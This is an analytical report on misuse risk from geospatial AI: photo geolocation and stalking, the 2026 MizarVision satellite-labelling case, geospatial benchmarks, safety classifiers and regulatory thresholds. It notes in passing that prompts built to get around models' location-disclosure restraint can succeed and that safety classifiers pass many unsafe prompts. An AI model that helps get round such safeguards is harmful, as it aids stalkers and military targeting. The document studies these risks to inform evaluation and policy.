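If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and a checker catches and corrects 80% of its errors, each step ends up right 98% of the time, and the chance of completing 10 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 35% to 82%. A person is often the best checker, since another model may make the same mistakes as the first. Human checking works well for photo geolocation because a person can compare a proposed place with street-level pictures in minutes. A model that is right only a quarter of the time can therefore still save an investigator or a stalker days of work.

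### The danger to private persons

Shi and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that 2.7 million people in the United States experienced stalking involving technology in 2019. Worldwide tests may understate what a stalker could do with a model, because the model starts with no background information, whereas a stalker often knows the victim's city and has dozens of their photographs. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) found that models could infer home addresses or neighbourhoods from pictures that included selfies in private settings. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that, on a small subset of those pictures, GPT-5 placed 20% within 1 km of the true location and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23%.

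Text can also reveal where people live. Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation* describes a test in which models with web search tried to locate the homes of 1,697 social-media users from their posts. A security service looking for a dissident in hiding could check a model's guess against phone records or send officers to look. It would also have trained analysts, so the model may give it little uplift on any one case. The model would help it more by examining thousands of accounts that its analysts would never have had time for.

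People can protect some pictures before posting them. Shi and colleagues built a tool that edits about three revealing details per picture so that they point to a false location. It reduced the share of pictures that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km of their true location from 26% to 4%. Such edits are reasonable for a holiday snapshot, but they would ruin a photograph meant as evidence of a war crime, and they don't protect pictures already online.

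### What refusals can and cannot do

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can watch for abuse, close accounts and train the model to refuse some requests. But a model that refused to locate any photograph would also block journalists, rescuers and tourists asking about a landmark. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models adjust the detail of their answers to the setting. It finds that models often reveal too much in sensitive settings and that prompts designed to get around their restraint can succeed.

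*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same test on four small open models. Depending on the picture, the right answer was to give at most a broad region, name the country or city, or give the exact place. The models chose the level of detail that human judges considered appropriate for only 33% to 47% of pictures. Adding a written privacy policy to the prompt changed this by less than five percentage points in either direction. A more basic difficulty is that a model cannot tell from a picture of a house whether the owner or a stalker uploaded it.

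A visible notice can be surprisingly effective at preventing geolocation. When Zhang and colleagues added a watermark stating that geolocation was not allowed, both the plain models and the team's agent refrained from locating the photographs. But anyone determined to find the place could presumably crop the watermark out.

A low score may also reflect a model's refusals rather than its inability, because some tests count refusals as misses. Jiang and colleagues did this after telling the models that they must always answer, and Anthropic does it in its GeoText test. Someone who got around the refusals could therefore do better than the score suggests.

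Monitoring gives providers a second chance to stop abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes surveillance among seven kinds of misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Basu (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. However, a company can shut down only the operations it notices, and by then they may already have obtained something useful.

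None of these controls apply to someone who runs an open model on their own computer. According to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*, the open-source agent GeoVista reached 73% accuracy at city level on its developers' own test, close to the leading commercial models. Anthropic found that the open-weights models it tested on intelligence tasks lagged behind the best closed ones but were often still capable enough to cause concern. A hosted service's refusal may still stop a casual stalker who would never install a model, but a security agency could download an open one.

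## The 2026 Gulf war as a test case

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began Operation Epic Fury, a campaign of air strikes against Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at American bases around the Gulf. Just over a week before the strikes began, the Chinese company MizarVision had started posting satellite images of American forces gathering in the region, and had used its AI software to label the aircraft and missile batteries in them. It kept posting after the fighting began, and US intelligence officials reportedly concluded that its images were helping Iran choose targets.

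Public evidence shows that Iran could have used the labels. The evidence on whether Iran used them is much weaker, and the evidence on whether they changed what Iran hit is weaker still.

### What MizarVision published

MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, owns no satellites. It runs its software on other companies' satellite images and combines the results with the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* dates the first large batch of images to 20 February. An image from 27 February, the day before the war began, showed about 11 F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post story, describes other posts that gave the number and types of aircraft at bases in Saudi Arabia and Qatar and reported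 the movement of two aircraft carriers to the region.

Some of the company's claims are doubtful. It says it was tracking the American build-up "months in advance" of the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Analysts told the Post that the raid surprised Beijing, so either the claim is exaggerated or Beijing did not act on the warning. The Wall Street Journal could not verify MizarVision's claims about American ships and aircraft, according to a report that To Vima carried in April.

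It is also unclear whether the software uses a geospatial foundation model or a conventional detector, or whether people draw some of the boxes by hand. A conventional detector could draw many of the boxes, since public training datasets already label military aircraft by type. A person in China's defence industry who knows the platform told the Post that it has no real-time access to American imaging sources. The person said its advantage is that it searches specifically for the American military, which Western firms rarely do.

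### More than 115 strikes

*Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (Reo, Magdy and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press report, measured the damage using satellite images from several providers and interviews with four regional officials. Through August, more than 115 drone and missile strikes damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with American equipment. Iran or militias it backs claimed all of these strikes. The equipment losses came to billions of dollars, and two of the officials said the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Gulf.

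Iran targeted early-warning systems first. Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), an account of the same investigation, reports that in the first two days strikes destroyed the protective enclosures around radars in Kuwait and Bahrain and hit portable radars in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. MizarVision's recent images could have helped more in locating the portable radars than the fixed enclosures, which an old map would show.

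Analysts disagree about what Iran was trying to do. In *The War Above the War*, a Hudson Institute report, Kasapoglu argues that Iran concentrated on radars, refuelling aircraft and communications instead of trying to cause mass casualties. William Goodhind, an investigator quoted in another Washington Post story (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), thinks Iran deliberately struck accommodation buildings at several bases to kill as many people as possible. By March, Iran was launching fewer weapons at more carefully chosen targets. Kasapoglu infers from this that foreign imagery and AI were guiding it, but a force running short of missiles would also choose its targets more carefully.

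### The intelligence assessment and the sanctions

On 5 April, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported an assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*, the agency's officials believed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's images to plan missile and drone strikes. The public account does not include the evidence for this conclusion. The agency may have intercepted Iranian messages, or only noticed that Iran hit places MizarVision had labelled. Later that month, the Journal wrote that it could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery.

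The State Department imposed sanctions on 8 May. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) names four entities, and its allegations against them differ.

| Entity | What the department alleges | Did it supply Iran directly? |
|---|---|---|
| MizarVision | "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity" | not alleged |
| Earth Eye, a Chinese firm | "provided satellite imagery to Iran" | yes |
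| Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite operator | photographed US and allied bases "to support Iranian imagery requests" | implied |
| MINDEX, the export arm of Iran's defence ministry | promotes Iranian weapons at exhibitions abroad | no imagery involved |

The department sanctioned MizarVision under a provision for those who have given Iran arms-related services or assistance, but the only act by the company that the department describes is publication. That description would also fit a newspaper such as Le Monde, which had analysed sharp images of American fighters in Jordan shortly before the war. The allegations against Earth Eye and Chang Guang are more serious, and neither depends on AI.

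US officials have also contradicted one another. The fact sheet says satellite imagery enabled Iranian strikes. In September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, a White House official told the Journal that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. The first statement served to justify sanctions and the second to play down the damage, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

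### Whose satellites took the images

Hu Bo, who directs a Chinese research group that tracks American forces in the South China Sea, told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" a Chinese company's pre-war images came from US and European satellites, though many people had assumed the satellites were Chinese. An analyst can estimate a satellite's position from an image's content and timestamp, then compare it with published orbits. Hu also thought the images' sharpness matched Western satellites. As a Chinese analyst, he may have an interest in this conclusion, but others can check the method.

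The US House Select Committee on China worked in the opposite direction, starting with four Airbus satellites and looking for moments in a 48-hour window when each could have photographed a particular base. The satellite had to be in the right position and able to point its camera at the base, and there had to be enough daylight. The committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026) concludes that Airbus was the most plausible source. Airbus replied that the committee's letter contained many inaccuracies.

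Both methods can show which satellites could have taken a picture, but neither can show who bought it or passed it on. Two American operators, Vantor and Planet, deny supplying MizarVision, and Planet says it checked MizarVision's wartime images and found that they did not come from Planet satellites. A MizarVision representative said the company used both Western and Chinese suppliers but would not give the source of any particular image. If Hu is right about the pre-war images, MizarVision only selected and labeled pictures taken by Western satellites, and a rule covering only Chinese satellites would not have stopped it.

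### What else Iran had

Middle East Eye's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to attack US bases in Gulf* summarises a Financial Times report that the Revolutionary Guards bought a satellite from China in late 2024 for about $36.6 million, so Iran did not depend on a social-media account for images. The satellite, built by Earth Eye, takes images at half-metre resolution, about ten times sharper than those of the Guards' best previous satellite. Time-stamped lists of coordinates showed that Iranian commanders used the satellite to monitor American bases in March, before and after Iran struck them.

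Even these records leave some doubt about whether satellite images guided individual strikes. The satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March. Kasapoglu writes that five refuelling aircraft there were probably damaged on 13 March. If that date is right, only the first image could have guided the strike, and only if the satellite took it before the missiles arrived. The later two could have shown Iran the damage.

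Iran also has Khayyam, a Russian-built satellite with a resolution of about 0.7 m. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* considers it highly likely that Iran used Khayyam's images against American bases, but cites no log or order that would prove this.

According to several accounts, Russia also provided images. Ynet's *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that counted at least 24 Russian satellite surveys across 11 countries and said Moscow shared the images with Tehran. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to publicise such cooperation, but American officials have made similar claims. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* describes a CNN report that cited two of these officials and found that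 Russian satellites had passed over targets shortly before Iranian attacks.

The satellite passes add little evidence to what the officials said. Suppose ten satellites each come within range of a base once every two days. That makes five passes a day, or one about every five hours, so almost any strike would follow soon after a pass. Like the analysis of image orders before strikes on Ukraine, this one doesn't compare the periods before strikes with other times. Evidence that operators had pointed their cameras at the base would also strengthen the case.

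The most serious official claim concerns an attack on 17 July, when Iranian missiles hit a housing area at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. According to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026), US officials told the Journal that Iran had obtained sharp images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack. They did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement, and Beijing rejected the allegation. Nothing in their claim refers to AI labels or points to MizarVision's public posts.

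Other useful information was on ordinary online maps. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four heavily damaged bases for Bellingcat. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, Google Maps labelled the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, all of which Iran destroyed. Vandermeersch confirmed the headquarters label by matching the building's layout and flagpoles to a US military publicity photograph. User reviews of the gym also indicated when it was busiest, which a satellite image of its roof could not show.

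The bases had operated for years and were not secret. Phone location data may have revealed more. Vandermeersch cites a Reuters report that US officials believed adversaries were using commercially available location data to target American troops in war zones. Task & Purpose reported that hundreds of service members in the Middle East were still sharing their locations through fitness apps eight years after Strava's heat map exposed running routes at military bases.

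Vandermeersch's evidence has the same gap as the case against MizarVision. A map label on a building that Iran later hit does not show that anyone in Iran looked at the map, and the experts Vandermeersch consulted said Iran had other sources. The map labels still matter for measuring uplift, even if Iran never used them, because they were an available alternative.

### Did the labels reach the people who chose the targets?

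The posts were public, so Iranian planners could easily have seen them. The House committee points out that MizarVision labelled the exact types of aircraft that Iran later destroyed at one base. The match is weaker evidence that Iran used the posts than it may seem, because the same types of aircraft often stay at a base for weeks. The company also covered many of the largest American bases in the region, so Iran could hardly have attacked those bases without hitting places that MizarVision had labelled.

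A better test would look within a single base. Suppose a base has 200 buildings, aircraft and radars, of which MizarVision labelled 20, and Iran hits ten of the 200. If Iran chose at random, the expected number of labelled targets among the ten would be

10 × 20 / 200 = 1.

If eight of the ten targets had labels, the overlap would probably not be chance. But a labelling company and a missile planner could each have picked the most valuable aircraft independently. A fair test would compare labelled and unlabelled targets of similar value.

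Copied mistakes would be more convincing evidence that Iran used MizarVision's labels. If MizarVision had labelled an empty shelter as a radar site, no other source had made the same mistake, and Iran had then fired a missile at it, the label would be the most likely explanation for the strike. No such case is known.

The records that could settle the question are mostly in Iran or with intelligence agencies. A target file containing a MizarVision image would be strong evidence, as would an intercepted message sending such an image to a missile unit. Web logs showing visits from Iranian military networks would prove access but not use. The coordinate lists that the Financial Times obtained are the nearest public equivalent, but they concern Iran's own satellite.

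### Would Iran have struck the same places anyway?

Iran could have used MizarVision's labels in every strike and still gained little from them. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 70 of 100 strikes hit fixed buildings and radars that Iran had known about for years, and 30 hit aircraft and portable equipment. If Iran's other sources would have revealed the targets of 24 of those 30 strikes, 94 of the 100 could have happened without the labels, and the uplift would be the remaining six.

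The fixed targets are the easiest to assess. The United States sold Qatar a large early-warning radar for $1.1 billion in 2013, and Kasapoglu reports that Iran damaged it with drones costing $20,000 to $60,000 each. Iran had more than a decade to locate it. Labels for a gym or a headquarters would also be easier to get from Google Maps than from a detector.

The strongest case that the labels mattered involves aircraft that had only recently arrived. On 27 March, Iran damaged or destroyed an American radar plane at Prince Sultan Air Base. A planner would have needed to know roughly where it was parked. MizarVision had published images of aircraft at that base. But Iran's own satellite had photographed the base two weeks earlier, and US officials told CNN that Russian satellites played a vital role in the attack.

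Officials told the Journal that early Iranian strikes often missed militarily significant targets and that accuracy seemed to improve over the summer. If MizarVision's labels had been the main help, the early strikes would probably have been accurate too, since the company was posting before the first missile was launched. Other things also changed, however. The early strikes damaged American radars, which made later attacks easier, and Iran had months to learn from its misses.

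Dated target lists would be the best evidence of uplift. If a target was on a list before 20 February, the images MizarVision posted from that date could not have helped Iran identify it. For targets added later, investigators would need to know what images and reports Iran's planners had at the time. If the planners could have identified a target from another source that same day, it would not count towards uplift, even if they used MizarVision's images.

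### Was the gain from the model, the imagery or the publication?

Even if the labels did help, someone deciding what to restrict would still need to know which part of MizarVision's work was responsible. The company obtained recent images, labeled them with software, and released the results publicly.

Their value depends on who receives them. In a made-up example, an actor wants a current list of the aircraft at 12 bases. Examining an image by eye takes an hour, and checking one that is already labeled takes ten minutes. The state in the table has its own recent images, while the armed group has none.

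| What MizarVision publishes | State with its own images | Armed group without images |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12 hours | no list |
| images without labels | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| images with labels | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The armed group needs the published images, but the state gains nothing from them. The labels save each actor ten hours. But if the state could run a public aircraft detector on its own images, it could save roughly the same time without MizarVision, and the company's labels would give it almost no uplift.

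Ten hours would matter little against a plane parked for a week, but a lot against one that moves every night. When asked about adversaries giving Iran intelligence, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth said American forces "move things around". Publication can also be slow. If MizarVision posted an image two days after the satellite took it, a planner with same-day images would have little reason to wait for the post.

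To separate the three effects, an investigator would need the original images with their capture times, the software's raw output and a record of any staff corrections. Comparing the capture times with the time of each post would show how old the information was when it became public. The investigator would also need to know what Iran's satellites and foreign suppliers had delivered by then. Public sources provide only fragments of this evidence. The most complete record, the satellite logs, comes from a source that did not need MizarVision.

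Iran clearly had high-resolution images from some source. Truthout reports that The Washington Post based a damage review on more than 100 such images released by Iranian state-affiliated outlets, and found no signs of manipulation when it checked them against lower-resolution images. By then, Planet was withholding images of the war zone at the US government's request. The Iranian images showed damage, so they cannot prove what Iran had before each strike, but they make it less likely that Iran relied on public posts.

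### From an incident to an evaluation

AI incident databases are poorly suited to a case like this. The OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East*, an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, classes MizarVision's posts as an incident in which AI indirectly caused harm. It calls the AI system's role "pivotal" but notes that direct causation is unconfirmed. Measuring the danger of geospatial models by counting such entries would include strikes that might have happened anyway.

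The case is still useful to an evaluator because it shows that a route to harm exists. A small company without satellites obtained sharp images of military bases, labelled the aircraft and published the results where an enemy could see them. But the case does not measure uplift, because nobody knows how the same attacks would have gone without the labels. Even if all the images behind the 17 July attack came from Chinese suppliers, the number of people killed would not measure how much a model added.

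The war can also help an evaluator choose realistic conditions. A test of uplift for Iran should give the comparison group half-metre images, online maps and a list of known bases, because Iran had all of these. If the comparison group had only free 10 m images to start with, almost any model would look dangerous. A test for a militia might reasonably give the comparison group less, though the State Department says the satellite company Chang Guang supplied images to the Houthis in Yemen, so some militias may also have access to commercial images.

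Researchers could measure the software's contribution with archived images from the weeks before the war. One group of trained analysts would list the aircraft and radars at several bases by eye, and another would do the same with a model's labels. The difference in time and accuracy would show how much the labels could have helped someone who already had the pictures, though not what Iran did in 2026.

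## What existing benchmarks and safety frameworks test

The standard benchmarks for geospatial models score a model by how closely its output matches known answers for a fixed set of images. Most of the answers concern land cover, crops, floods and building outlines, because most users want to map these. The benchmarks do not compare analysts who have a model's help with analysts who do not.

For outlines, the usual score is overlap:

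overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

A model can score badly on overlap and still find nearly every building. If it outlines a 10 m square building at the right size but 2 m too far east, the two squares share 80 m² and together cover 120 m², so the overlap is 67%. That is a poor result for a property map, but it is almost as useful as a perfect outline to someone who only wants to know where the building is.

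### GEO-Bench-2 and its capability groups

Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) designed *GEO-Bench-2* to avoid judging models by a single overall score. They chose 19 public datasets from 35 candidates, dropping those on which most good models scored about the same. They sorted the 19 into nine overlapping groups and fine-tuned 14 models on them.

| Group | What its datasets share | Top-ranked model |
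|---|---|---|
| Core | a balanced selection from the other groups | Clay |
| Pixel-wise | a label or value for every pixel | Clay |
| Classification | labels for a whole image | DINOv3, web version |
| Detection | boxes or outlines around objects | ConvNeXt, trained on ordinary photographs |
| Multi-temporal | images from several dates | TerraMind |
| Finer than 10 m | sharper images | DINOv3, satellite version |
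| 10 m and coarser | mostly free images | TerraMind |
| Colour and near infrared | few bands | DINOv3, satellite version |
| Multispectral | bands beyond visible colour that the task needs | TerraMind |

No model led in every group. Clay, which has 86 million parameters, ranked first in the core group, ahead of models up to seven times its size. The satellite version of DINOv3 ranked first on high-resolution images but tenth in the core group and eleventh in detection. Its developer could accurately describe it as below average overall, but that would hide how well it performs for a military planner who has high-resolution images.

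The detection group covers wading birds, cattle, crop parcels and electrical substations, but no ships, aircraft or vehicles. Simumba and colleagues say they struggled to find detection datasets with suitable open licences. The cattle test resembles military vehicle detection in the size of its objects in pixels. A cow about 2.4 m long spans 24 pixels at 0.1 m resolution, roughly as many as a 7 m vehicle spans at 0.3 m. But a pasture has few objects that a model could mistake for a cow, while a town has many vehicles that resemble military ones.

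The way the benchmark combines scores also hides what an evaluator of misuse most needs to see. Simumba and colleagues first rescale each dataset's results:

rescaled score = (score − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

A rescaled score of 1 means the best result among the models tested, even if that model missed most of the targets. Each group's score is the average of the middle half of its results, and the rest are discarded as outliers. Suppose a model's rescaled scores are 0.3 for birds, 0.4 for cattle, 0.5 for crops and 1.0 for substations. The group score is the average of 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.45. If the substation score fell to 0.5, the group score would still be 0.45. This is a reasonable way to find a good all-round model, but someone worried about attacks on power grids should look at the substation result by itself.

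Some low ranks may come from the test setup. Simumba and colleagues attached the same standard detection software to every model, and note that it favours one family of networks, which may explain why many geospatial models did poorly. Freezing the models instead of fine-tuning them changed the order of more than 20% of model pairs. Five of the benchmark's datasets include radar images, but it has no separate group for radar, so it gives only weak evidence about searches at night or through cloud. Its coverage also leans towards Europe and North America, so it gives only weak evidence about searches in most places where wars are being fought.

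*GEOBench-VLM* (2024), a benchmark for vision-language models, comes closer to military work because it includes counting aircraft, but its scores are out of date. The best model in 2024 averaged 41.7%, a little more than twice the score from guessing. Two years later, the best average on RRS-10K, a test of military scenes, was 71%, though the questions were different.

### When papers disagree about the same model

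Even a relevant benchmark score can be unreliable. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann et al., 2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and compared results that different papers reported for the same model on the same benchmark with nominally the same procedure. The first version of the audit found disagreements of at least 10 points in 46 of 301 comparisons. A revised version found 18 in 252, as well as 29 disagreements of between 5 and 10 points. In one case, the reported scores for a model called CROMA differed by 32 points.

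The revised figures are less alarming, since about four in five comparisons agree to within 5 points, but small differences between models are still hard to interpret. If a regulator treated a 5-point improvement over existing models as a warning sign, differences in testing procedure could often produce a false warning or hide a real improvement.

Corley and colleagues suggest several causes. Some papers copy a score from an earlier paper that used different settings. Others rerun a competing model but tune it less carefully than its developers did. This weaker tuning matters especially for judging danger. A team presenting a new model has little incentive to tune an old one well, so a low score in a rival's paper is weak evidence that a model is harmless. A high score deserves more attention, but it can be inflated, for instance when the test images come from places close to the training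 images.

Corley and colleagues left three well-known detection benchmarks, DOTA, DIOR and FAIR1M, out of their count of disagreements because papers use the same name for different scoring methods. These are the tests most relevant to finding military equipment, so published detection scores may be even harder to compare than the audit's figures suggest.

The papers often have no benchmark in common. They used 401 different benchmarks, and 35% of the papers with usable data used none of the ten most common. Corley and colleagues also warn that accuracy on small image patches may not predict the accuracy of a finished map. In the Missouri missile-site search, the false positive rates differed between patches and the finished map.

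An outside evaluator could answer many of these questions by running the models, but 39% of the papers released no weights. Another 19% published code without a trained model, so an evaluator would have to repeat the training. Withholding weights keeps a model from casual misusers, but it does not show that the model is weak, and the developer and its customers can still use it. Corley and colleagues want weights published by default, which would help both evaluators and misusers.

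### GeoSAFE tests whether software recognises a harmful request

*GeoSAFE* (Sanda, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety benchmark of 11,694 text prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe, in six hazard categories: environmental hazards, urban safety, public health and well-being, infrastructure risk, agriculture and land use, and privacy and surveillance. A language model wrote the prompts, and the team checked the labels by hand. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, rated the unsafe prompt "Identify buildings with easiest access to restricted areas" as safe.

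The team tested classifiers and general language models on 2,239 of the prompts. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Unsafe prompts passed as safe | Safe prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| WalledGuard | 47.9% | 0.8% |
| WildGuard | 36.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33.6% | 0% |
| Mistral | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Olmo 2, given examples | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| GeoSAFEGuard | 4.6% | 0.4% |

WalledGuard, a classifier built for safety screening, let through nearly half of the unsafe prompts. Olmo 2 caught almost all of them but also flagged most of the safe prompts, which would make a mapping assistant useless.

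GeoSAFEGuard is the team's version of Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on 9,335 prompts from the same collection. Its error rates are probably low partly because it learned how this team labels prompts. When five outside participants labelled a sample of 120 prompts, their majority verdict matched the team's label only 83% of the time. GeoSAFEGuard matches the team's labels more often than that, so its score may not predict well how it would handle real requests.

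These results measure whether models recognise harmful requests, not whether they could carry them out. A chatbot could fail to recognise a request to find restricted buildings as harmful and also be unable to find any. GeoSAFE cannot test Prithvi and OlmoEarth because they don't take written requests. The test is more useful for an agent that turns plain-language requests into searches, but it still has a large gap, since none of its six categories covers military targeting.

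### Weapons of mass destruction and military targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers debating dangerous AI have concentrated on the hypothetical risk that models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected intelligence, surveillance and target selection, for which armed forces already use AI. They also object to compute thresholds, because training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do.

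The main examples Khlaaf and colleagues give are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used in choosing targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not foundation models. The examples show that AI targeting is real and deadly, but the evidence that commercial foundation models add to it is weaker. Much of what the researchers cite for this is proposals and marketing by defence contractors.

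Their complaint has some support in AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and loss of control. Neither had a category for surveillance or targeting. Companies revise these documents often, and some test for more than their frameworks require. Anthropic, for example, has measured how well models work out where photographs were taken and find the homes of social-media users.

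Khlaaf and colleagues propose that developers remove personal data from the training sets of commercial models and keep military systems separate from those models. This could limit the information a chatbot can provide about a particular person. It would have no effect on a model trained on satellite images at 10 m resolution, in which no person is visible, and little effect on one that recognises aircraft.

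### What NIST asks of developers

The most detailed official guidance on misuse is the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance is voluntary and sets seven objectives. Developers should identify how someone might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish an account of what they did.

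To identify the risk, a developer writes a "threat profile" before training. The profile names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. The draft contains no geospatial example, but the format suits one well:

| Part of the profile | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | an armed group that can buy satellite images but has few analysts |
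| Chain of tasks | obtain recent images, find aircraft, identify the valuable ones, attack before they move |
| Where the model helps | finding and identifying the aircraft |
| Harm | deaths and destroyed aircraft |

NIST then tells developers to compare the model with tools the actor already has. It calls the difference marginal risk, which is close in meaning to uplift. In this example, the existing tools would include a public aircraft detector and labelled images like those MizarVision posted.

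The draft's advice on measurement also addresses several weaknesses of the benchmarks. It says testers should try to get the best possible performance from a model, including by fine-tuning it. When interpreting the results, they should allow for any extra effort a real attacker could make. NIST suggests starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more realistic ones, such as controlled trials with people, when the first results suggest a danger or are inconclusive. It also warns that an alarming result on one of the initial tests may not hold up under realistic conditions.

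Most geospatial models fall outside the scope of NIST's draft guidelines on misuse risk. The draft takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from a since-revoked 2023 executive order, which requires "at least tens of billions of parameters". The largest version of DINOv3 has 7 billion. A footnote acknowledges that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, but leaves them to other guidance. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. It has none on surveillance or targeting.

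Schuett, Williams and colleagues, a group of independent experts, commented on the first draft of the guidance in a response with the same title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They suggested stating explicitly that image-only models are too narrow to meet the definition. They also suggested that parts of the guidance might apply to some narrow models with serious dual-use potential, such as biological design tools. A satellite-image detector fits both descriptions because it handles only images and could help an attacker. The experts do not say which consideration should take precedence.

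### Why compute and revenue thresholds miss these models

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, apply to developers of frontier models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law has the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

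OlmoEarth is nowhere near the compute threshold. Herzog and colleagues give the base model's size as 90 million parameters and say that it processed about 100 billion tokens, or small pieces of input, during training. A common rule of thumb for this kind of network gives

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 90 million × 100 billion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹.

The threshold is almost 2 million times higher than the number of operations used to train OlmoEarth. That estimate is rough, but OlmoEarth would still fall far below the threshold if it were off by a factor of 100. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which is still nearly 2,000 times what OlmoEarth needed.

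The law does not apply to a small model just because its developer has high revenue. Google earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would have to publish a framework for any frontier model it operates in New York. That framework would not have to cover AlphaEarth, which has about 480 million parameters and is almost certainly far below the compute threshold.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most targeting, so lowering the thresholds would not be enough. The definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. A model that labels aircraft for a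 commander who then orders a strike does none of these.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This would exclude much open-source intelligence. The July attack in Jordan killed three soldiers, so it would have been below the casualty threshold even if a frontier model had chosen the target.

### The case for leaving small models out

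These gaps are partly deliberate, for good reasons. Frontier AI laws concern disasters on the scale of a pandemic, and a model that saves an image analyst a few hours is a much smaller danger. NIST adds that a model is often only one of several factors that lead to harm.

Compliance would also be a heavy burden for the people with the most to gain from these models. Herzog and colleagues built OlmoEarth for environmental and humanitarian groups, most of which cannot afford to train or fine-tune a model. The team's partners use it for mangrove conservation, ecosystem mapping and food security. The developers of such models are often universities or non-profits, which would find it hard to pay for a safety framework and outside reviewers. New York's law already exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

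A size threshold would also be a bad way to single out geospatial models. The ConvNeXt network that scored highest in GEO-Bench-2's detection group has 390 million parameters and was trained on ordinary photographs. A threshold low enough to cover OlmoEarth, which has 90 million parameters, would also cover that network and a vast number of other image classifiers, including many that sort personal photos or inspect factory parts.

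The argument for exemption is much weaker when a model has a clear military purpose. OlmoEarth is a general tool that someone might adapt to find missile sites, whereas a detector trained on labelled missile batteries already finds them. The detector may be the smaller model, in which case parameter counts would wrongly rank it as less dangerous. The training labels, the sharpness of the images and the model's performance on the task would be better indicators of the danger. Rules based on these would affect far fewer developers than a low compute threshold. However, someone would first have to decide which labels are sensitive, and many datasets of ships and aircraft have ordinary civilian uses.

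## How to test a model for dangerous capability

NIST's threat profile describes who might misuse a model and how. Testing whether the model would help them requires an experiment in which people attempt the same task with and without it. The 2017 Missouri study of missile sites came close to this, although it aimed to speed up analysts' work. Researchers who study whether AI could help people make biological weapons have since run larger and more careful trials, and many of their methods also suit satellite images.

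An evaluation can follow six steps:

1. Name the actor, including its images, skills and goal.
2. Choose tasks that this actor would have to perform.
3. Choose the baselines, meaning the tools to compare the model with.
4. Bring out the most the model can do within a stated budget.
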